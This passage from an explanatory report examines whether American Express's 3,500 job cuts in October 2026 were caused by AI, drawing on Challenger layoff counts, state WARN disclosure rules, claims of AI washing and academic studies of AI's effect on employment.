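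The American Express cuts are also too recent to have contributed to the fall in jobs since May 2025, unless some positions disappeared before the announcement. They will not add much later either. Even if all the American Express and Visa cuts were in the United States, they would total 6,100 jobs, just under 5% of that fall.

US figures are a poor test for the British banks because Barclays expects the changes to affect its UK arm most, HSBC's reported wealth cuts are in Britain, and Standard Chartered employs most of its people in Asia. Morgan Stanley warned in late 2025 that European banks could lose more than 200,000 jobs over five years as they adopt AI, according to Cameron. Testing that forecast would require European employment data.

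The US figures do not rule out an effect from AI. Insurers employ many people to process claims and answer customers, so AI could have contributed to the job losses there, even though the best-known announcements came from banks. But net employment can also fall because of weak business, mergers or work moving abroad. Showing that AI was responsible would require evidence that jobs fell faster in occupations where companies had adopted it than in similar ones where they had not.

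## How much of the cut can be attributed to AI?

American Express has not said how many of the 3,500 job cuts are due to AI, and no outside count or official notice gives a number. According to Le Caillec, AI influenced the plan, but there is no evidence that it has taken over the work of the people who will leave. The company's rapid hiring in 2022 and its history of trimming management could explain much of the cut without AI.

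### How Challenger counts AI job cuts

Most figures for AI layoffs in the United States come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Every month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. Sellers reports that employers had cited AI for 120,136 cuts through September 2026, about 21% of the total and more than any other reason. By the end of November the number was 142,393, compared with 54,694 a year earlier, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

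Two cases in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) show how the firm decides which reason to record for a job cut. It attributed Visa's cuts to AI because Visa had described an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work. The Bronx hospital system Montefiore cut 12 nursing posts after adopting new software. The nurses' union blamed AI, the hospital called that misleading, and Challenger put the posts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". Challenger uses this category when an employer names new technology as the main reason and only alludes to AI.

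Challenger's July figures for each reason add up exactly to the month's total, so it counts each job under a single reason. If a company cuts 1,000 jobs, 300 because software now does the work and 700 because sales have fallen, Challenger will add either all 1,000 or none to its AI count unless the company gives the split. Challenger probably counted all of Visa's cut under AI, even though CNBC's source said AI was only one factor.

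How the cuts are categorized also affects the trend. Challenger recorded 20,219 cuts as "possibly AI" in 2025 but only 12 in the first seven months of 2026. Counting these as AI cuts would raise the 2025 total from 54,836 to about 75,000 and lower the increase in 2026 from roughly 160% to 90%. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from employers naming AI more plainly.

The monthly figures swing widely. The August and September row below comes from subtracting the July totals from the September ones.

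| 2026 | All announced cuts | Citing AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| Total | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

A few large announcements can move the monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI, so its swing between October and November cannot mean that employers nearly stopped using AI and then started again. The biggest announcement in November was probably Procter & Gamble's. The company wants 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply by 2030 and gave AI as one of the reasons. Ohio, where it has its headquarters, accounted for 15,790 of that month's cuts, up from 1,380 a year before, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Challenger records the full announced number even when a company will take years to reach it,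 so the 2026 total may include jobs that will still exist in 2029.

Challenger's count leaves out most layoffs. US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so Challenger's eleven-month total equals less than 4% of layoffs and discharges over that period. The count also leaves out attrition and cancelled hiring, unless an employer announces them as job cuts.

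### Did Challenger count American Express?

Challenger almost certainly did not attribute the American Express cuts to AI in October. Its AI total for the month was 1,265, about a third of the 3,500 jobs American Express cut. The totals for September, October and November add up exactly to the year's figure, so Challenger has not revised October's total since.

Challenger could still have counted the American Express cuts under AI. It could have included only the US jobs, about 1,180 if the company spread the cuts in proportion to its workforce, but American Express gave no US figure and Challenger normally records the number announced. Challenger could also have added the cuts in November, a month late. More likely, it filed them under another reason, such as restructuring or cost-cutting.

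If so, it is hard to see why Challenger treated Visa and American Express differently. Visa linked its cuts to a change in how people work, and Le Caillec said American Express was restructuring partly "to prepare for AI". He said this to CNBC, though, and Squeri did not mention AI in his quoted explanation on the call, so Challenger may have relied on the call. Including the 3,500 would raise the year's total by only 2.5%, but it would nearly quadruple October's AI figure, to 4,765.

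### What layoff notices reveal

Official notices are harder for a company to shape than remarks to journalists. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act applies to employers with at least 100 employees. It requires 60 days' notice of layoffs that affect 50 or more people at one location, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). Under the full rule, those people must also make up at least a third of the site's staff, unless 500 or more are losing their jobs.

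New York's WARN Act covers employers with 50 or more employees and requires 90 days' notice. A mass layoff is one that affects at least 25 people who make up at least a third of the site, or at least 250 people regardless of their share (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*). Since March 2025, employers have had to indicate in a checkbox on the form whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the layoffs. Those that tick it must name the technology.

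In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices in New York and none of them ticked the box. The National Law Review suggests that either AI is not contributing to mass layoffs in the state or employers are not reporting it. The first explanation is hard to accept in full, because by Challenger's count employers cited AI in 4.5% of the cuts they announced nationwide in 2025, and the same share of 160 companies would be about seven. That comparison is rough, since a few large employers account for many of the AI cuts, but zero is still surprisingly low.

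The two sources also cover different things. An executive can tell investors that AI will change the company without claiming that it caused a particular layoff, while the form is a statement to the state about specific jobs. A lawyer would probably advise leaving the box empty unless the link between AI and those jobs was clear. American Express could honestly leave it empty if it is removing managers now and will automate later.

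News coverage of the October cuts mentions no layoff notice from American Express, and there may never be many. If the company cut 5% of the staff at every office, a New York site would need 5,000 employees for the cut to reach the 250 people that trigger a state notice, and a site would need 10,000 to trigger one under the federal rule. Closing an office or concentrating the cuts in one place could trigger a notice at much lower numbers. But notices would not cover jobs outside the United States, where two-thirds of the staff work, or posts that disappear through attrition. There is also a delay, because New York employees given notice on the day of the announcement could have stayed on the payroll until 21 January 2027.

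Other states are starting to ask employers similar questions. California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, counts three states with such rules. In August, New York legislators and unions urged the governor to sign a broader bill that would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Regular reports could capture slower hiring, which layoff notices don't cover.

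### Do companies exaggerate the role of AI?

Chief executives have a motive for AI washing, because blaming AI for job cuts sounds modern and avoids admitting to weak sales or past overhiring. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, thinks that naming AI in an announcement "can win over investors", and says employers have gone from hedging about it to citing it aggressively. Block's shares rose after it announced deep cuts and credited AI tools. But Goldman Sachs analysts found in late 2025 that the shares of companies that had recently announced layoffs fell by about 2% on average.

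Challenger's data are consistent with the suspicion that employers now attribute to AI cuts they would once have explained differently. AI-attributed cuts rose by about 88,000 in the first eleven months of 2026, while cuts for all other reasons fell by about 566,000. Roughly half of that fall came from the end of the federal government's mass dismissals of 2025. Much of the rest came from reasons that overlap with AI, such as cost-cutting. Employers cited cost-cutting for 50,437 cuts in October 2025 alone, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025), but for only 34,702 in the first seven months of 2026. They may have started to describe the same decisions differently, or they may have had less need to cut costs. The count can't distinguish between these explanations.

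In October 2025, Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in a message to staff that discussed both AI and the need for fewer management layers, and many reports treated them as AI layoffs. Days later, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" and blamed the layers Amazon had added as it grew. Jassy had reason to play down AI, since employees were worried about it, but his explanation is close to the one Squeri gave a year later.

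Many companies have cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work in future. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed about 1,000 executives in December 2025 for a *Harvard Business Review* article, *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (2026). About 60% said their organisation had already reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, and 21% described the reductions as large. Only 2% reported large reductions because of AI already in use. A company that cuts jobs because it sincerely expects AI to do the work is not AI washing, since AI influenced the decision. But if it is wrong about the technology, the remaining staff will have to do the work.

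American Express appears to belong to this group, although it is removing managers before it automates work done mostly by other people. The accusation of AI washing applies more to some of the headlines than to the company, and it would be unfair to Squeri, who gave investors an explanation based on management structure.

### Do companies understate it?

The empty checkboxes in New York are the best sign that companies understate AI's role. Companies have reason to avoid naming AI, since doing so can anger customers, employees and unions, as Standard Chartered and Barclays both found. Andy Challenger expects companies to choose their words more carefully as disclosure rules spread, which could lead to fewer admissions and would make the effect of AI harder to track.

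Reduced hiring is a bigger gap in the evidence. If AI lets a company hire 60 new service representatives instead of 100, nobody is dismissed and the company doesn't have to explain the 40 jobs it didn't create. American Express may be an example, since by July its service staff had stopped growing even as its business grew. If AI contributed to that, it affected employment at American Express months before the October announcement without adding to Challenger's count.

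The same company can therefore overstate AI's part in a layoff that investors hear about and leave out AI's effect on jobs it never advertised. Adding up announcements cannot correct for these errors, so economists have turned to payroll and survey data.

### What studies of employment find

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, did more than any other study to suggest that people were already losing jobs to AI. It used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. In the November 2025 version of the paper, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated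 where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, and were much less apparent where they used it to assist their work.

The 16% fall in employment among young people in the most exposed occupations is relative to those in the least exposed, so it does not mean that 16% of them lost their jobs. For example, the relative fall would be 16% if employment rose by 6% in the least exposed occupations and fell by 11% in the most exposed. The paper also compares occupations within the same firm and month, which removes anything that affected the whole firm equally, such as a bad year for sales.

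Critics have focused on the timing. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic then cut back. A comparison within firms does not fully rule out this explanation, because a company short of money might stop hiring junior programmers before it stops hiring junior accountants or receptionists. Leaving out technology firms gave similar results, which weakens this objection but does not remove it.

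The Budget Lab at Yale University looked at the whole workforce and found much less. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues used the government's monthly household survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. They measured the change as the percentage of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the mix of an earlier date. In the 33 months after the release of ChatGPT, the mix changed only slightly faster than it had when the internet spread in the 1990s, and some of the change had begun before ChatGPT existed. The lab has continued to update the series.

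These two results are compatible. If young workers in highly exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce, for instance, a 16% decline in their employment would equal about 0.3% of all jobs, which would be hard to see in a survey of every occupation. The disagreement is mainly over whether AI caused the decline among young workers and whether the decline will spread to others.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had better information on who was using AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but neither their earnings nor their recorded hours had changed measurably by the end of 2024. The estimates in the paper's first version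 ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Strict employment law is unlikely to explain the result, because Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily. However, AI tools were much weaker in 2024 than in 2026.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard University, covers 285,000 US companies and identifies those adopting AI by their job advertisements for people to integrate it. From early 2023, junior employment at the adopting companies fell relative to the others, while senior employment kept rising. The junior decline came mostly from reduced hiring, with little sign of extra dismissals. Companies that advertise for AI specialists differ from others in many ways, but the result agrees with the Stanford one and supports the view that layoff counts miss part of the effect.

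Two papers from early 2026 found limited effects of AI on employment. *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which sells AI, measured exposure using records of what people do with the company's models. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but tentative evidence that young people were finding fewer new jobs in those occupations. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80% reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. A 0.7% reduction at American Express would be about 550 jobs, less than a sixth of the October cut.

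More recent labour statistics are mixed. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the data firm Lightcast, said that AI replacing workers en masse was not visible in the labour data. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that US employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but that unemployment fell to 4%. One month's total cannot show whether AI is reducing employment.

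None of these studies can identify the cause of a cut at a single company. They suggest that AI's effect so far has usually been slower hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI. Removing management layers, by contrast, mostly affects people who have worked longer.

### Do the tools do the work of the people leaving?

Attributing a job cut directly to AI requires showing that software now does most of what the employee did. American Express has described tools that answer questions, summarise calls and write code. In October, according to Sellers, Squeri said the company had launched its first conversational voice agents while keeping staff for cases that need personal attention. These tools could take over some of the work of service staff and engineers. The company has not described any tool that decides whom to promote or settles disputes between teams.

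Nearly all employees have access to AI, so managers may be using it to draft reports or prepare for meetings. If managers have an average of five direct reports, the company has 15,600 managers, and AI would have to free 22% of their time for the company to cut 3,500 of them without leaving work undone. If the average is eight, there are 9,750 managers, and AI would have to free 36% of their time. AI would have to free less time if some of the jobs cut were not managers' jobs, or if the company dropped some management work. American Express has not published any measurement of managers' time.

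Magrini advises employers to begin with a specific problem and test whether AI solves it better than the existing method. Human Resources Director adds that a plan looks much like ordinary cost-cutting if it doesn't specify the work being redesigned. In the quoted remarks, Le Caillec did not name the processes the company will automate.

### Do the cuts fall where AI is used most?

If AI were the main cause, the departments that use it most should lose a larger share of their staff than the rest of the company. Engineering is, in principle, the easiest department to check. American Express has more than 11,000 engineering staff with coding assistants, about 14% of its workforce, so an even cut across the company would remove about 490 of them. A loss of 1,000 would suggest that AI contributed, particularly if the company kept finishing as many projects.

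American Express has given no breakdown by department, so the number of jobs cut because of AI could be anything from zero upwards. The executives' comments about layers and spans of control suggest that the cuts affect managers in many departments, which does not closely match where the company uses AI tools.

Even a breakdown of the cuts would need careful reading, because technology departments often grow fast in good years and shrink when a company wants to save money, with or without AI. It would be more useful to compare similar teams that adopted AI tools at different times.

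### Does the work disappear or move?

A company can eliminate a position in New York and create a similar one in India, or pay a contractor to do the work. The announcement would look the same as if AI had replaced the worker. This is a realistic possibility at American Express, where about 19,000 of the 23,000 jobs added between 2014 and 2025 were outside the United States. Those jobs were not necessarily moved from the United States, since the company also has many customers abroad.

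Employers' stated reasons for job cuts are almost useless for detecting work moved abroad, because companies have good reason to call such moves restructuring. Employers cited international relocation for only 686 of the 477,033 cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted through July, or about one in 700.

American Express has not said whether it will replace any of the positions elsewhere, and Squeri's plan to invest the savings does not rule that out. Management jobs are harder to outsource than call-center jobs, so if the cuts do fall on managers, most of their work will probably go to the remaining managers or stop. Other positions among the 3,500 could be moved elsewhere more easily.

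### Would the company have cut the jobs without AI?

American Express would probably have made some cuts without AI. It set out to reduce management in 2008 and 2016, before generative AI, and it used one-off gains to help pay for restructuring in 2015. It also hired quickly after the pandemic. According to its annual reports, its workforce grew by 21% during 2022, from about 64,000 to 77,300. The October cut is equivalent to about a quarter of that increase. The hiring probably added team leaders and department heads, and some of these posts may look unnecessary once growth slows.

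Overhiring fits the emphasis on management layers better than AI does. But it explains the timing less well, because headcount has been roughly stable since the end of 2022 and the company could have trimmed management in any year since. The gain from the travel stake helps explain why the company acted in 2026. AI does too, because Le Caillec wants to simplify the company before automating more of its work.

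AI may therefore have affected the size or the date of the cut without being the reason for all of it. If American Express would otherwise have eliminated 2,500 positions in 2027, for example, AI would account for 1,000 of the 3,500 cuts and for the other 2,500 happening a year sooner. The company has published nothing that supports these numbers or any others. Squeri and his senior leaders know what they considered during the review, but even they might find it hard to say what they would have done if AI had not existed.
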